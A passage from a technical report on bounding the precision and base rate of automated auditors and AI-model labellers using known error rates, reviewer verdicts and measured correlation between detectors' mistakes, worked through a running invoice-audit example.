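The detectors may agree with one another because they are all responding to something unrelated to violations. Each detector's precision would then equal the base rate, which could be anything. Adding records or detectors would not help, because the proof works for any number of either. Assuming that each detector flags violations at least as often as clean records would not help either, because the detectors in the proof flag both equally often.

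The three-detector solution in the previous section could rule out such detectors only because it assumed that their errors were independent.

### Bounds from known error rates

Even rough outside information about error rates can narrow the range. Suppose tests on labelled records show that an auditor's recall is at least a and its specificity is at least b. If it flags a share w of all records, Chen and colleagues show that the base rate θ must satisfy

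(w + b − 1) ÷ b ≤ θ ≤ w ÷ a.

The auditor in the running example flags 1,000 of 100,000 records. Suppose its recall is at least 0.7 and its specificity at least 0.992. Its flags then include at least 70% of all violations, so there are at most 1,000 ÷ 0.7, or about 1,429, violations. It wrongly flags at most 0.8% of clean records, or about 798, so at least 202 flags are correct.

There are therefore between 202 and 1,429 violations, and precision is at least 20%. The true figures are 500 violations and 40% precision. These bounds use only one auditor's flags, so they hold no matter how strongly its errors depend on those of other detectors. Chen and colleagues also prove that, for yes-or-no verdicts, no method can narrow this range for the base rate without more information.

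Each change of 0.1 percentage points in the minimum specificity moves the minimum precision by about ten points, and if the minimum specificity were 99% instead of 99.2%, precision could be zero. The auditor's true specificity is 99.4%. To show that it is at least 99.2%, testers would typically need more than 5,000 known clean records that are representative of the rest. They would need only about 60 known violations to show that recall is at least 70%.

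Reviewers' verdicts can narrow the range further. They have confirmed 240 flags and refuted 160, so there are at least 240 violations and at most 840 correct flags. If recall is at least 70%, there are at most 1,200 violations (840 ÷ 0.7).

With several detectors, the analyst can calculate a range from each and keep only the overlap. Chen and colleagues tried this on 1,000 AI replies, 65% of which experts judged toxic. They used labels from GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 2, and the three ranges overlapped from 50% to 71%. The labels from GPT-4, the most accurate of the three, gave the same range on their own, so the other two models did not narrow it.

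The range widened to 35–73% when the researchers used only the number of models that called each reply toxic. An organisation should therefore record which detectors flagged each item, not just how many did.

### Measuring and reducing dependence

An organisation can use records whose answers it knows to measure the dependence between detectors. Kohli's estimate of effective votes stabilised after about 200 items. Chen and colleagues suggest calculating the correlations separately for violations and clean records.

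When violations are rare, the most useful clean records for measuring shared mistakes are those that one auditor has already wrongly flagged. In the running example, reviewers refuted 160 of the first auditor's flags. If the second auditor's errors were independent, it would flag about one of those 160 records. If it flags 33, the auditors probably share about a fifth of their false flags, a correlation of about 0.2.

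Using models from different companies may not make their errors much less correlated. Kohli found a mean correlation of about 0.44 between models from the same developer and 0.39 between models from different developers. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, strong models from different companies had a mean correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.07 between a strong model and a small open-weight one. But the small models were much less accurate, and low correlation alone doesn't make a detector useful, since one that flagged records at random would also make independent errors.

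Choosing detectors that use different evidence is probably better. For example, one might read the invoices, another search the supplier's contract for instalment terms, and a person phone the supplier. Checking the contract would tell many instalments apart from duplicate payments, which none of the three auditors at the start of this section could do.

The measured dependence also affects the precision estimate. Suppose the second auditor flags 192 of the 240 records where reviewers confirmed a violation, and 218 of the 600 records whose flags nobody can check. An analyst could use the second auditor to judge those 600 flags and apply the Rogan–Gladen formula to the result. The second auditor wrongly flags only 0.6% of ordinary clean records, and with that rate the formula gives 270 correct flags among the 600 and an overall precision of 51%.

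But the analyst needs to know how often the second auditor repeats the original auditor's mistakes. It did so on 33 of the 160 refuted flags, or 21%. With this rate, the formula gives about 160 correct flags among the 600 and an overall precision of 40%, which is the true value.

The analyst should still report a range. With only 160 refuted flags, the true rate of repeated mistakes could plausibly be from 15% to 28%, which would put overall precision between 34% and 44%. The precision range assumes that the second auditor makes mistakes at the same rates on flags people can check as on flags they cannot. Without that assumption, the range is still 24% to 84%.
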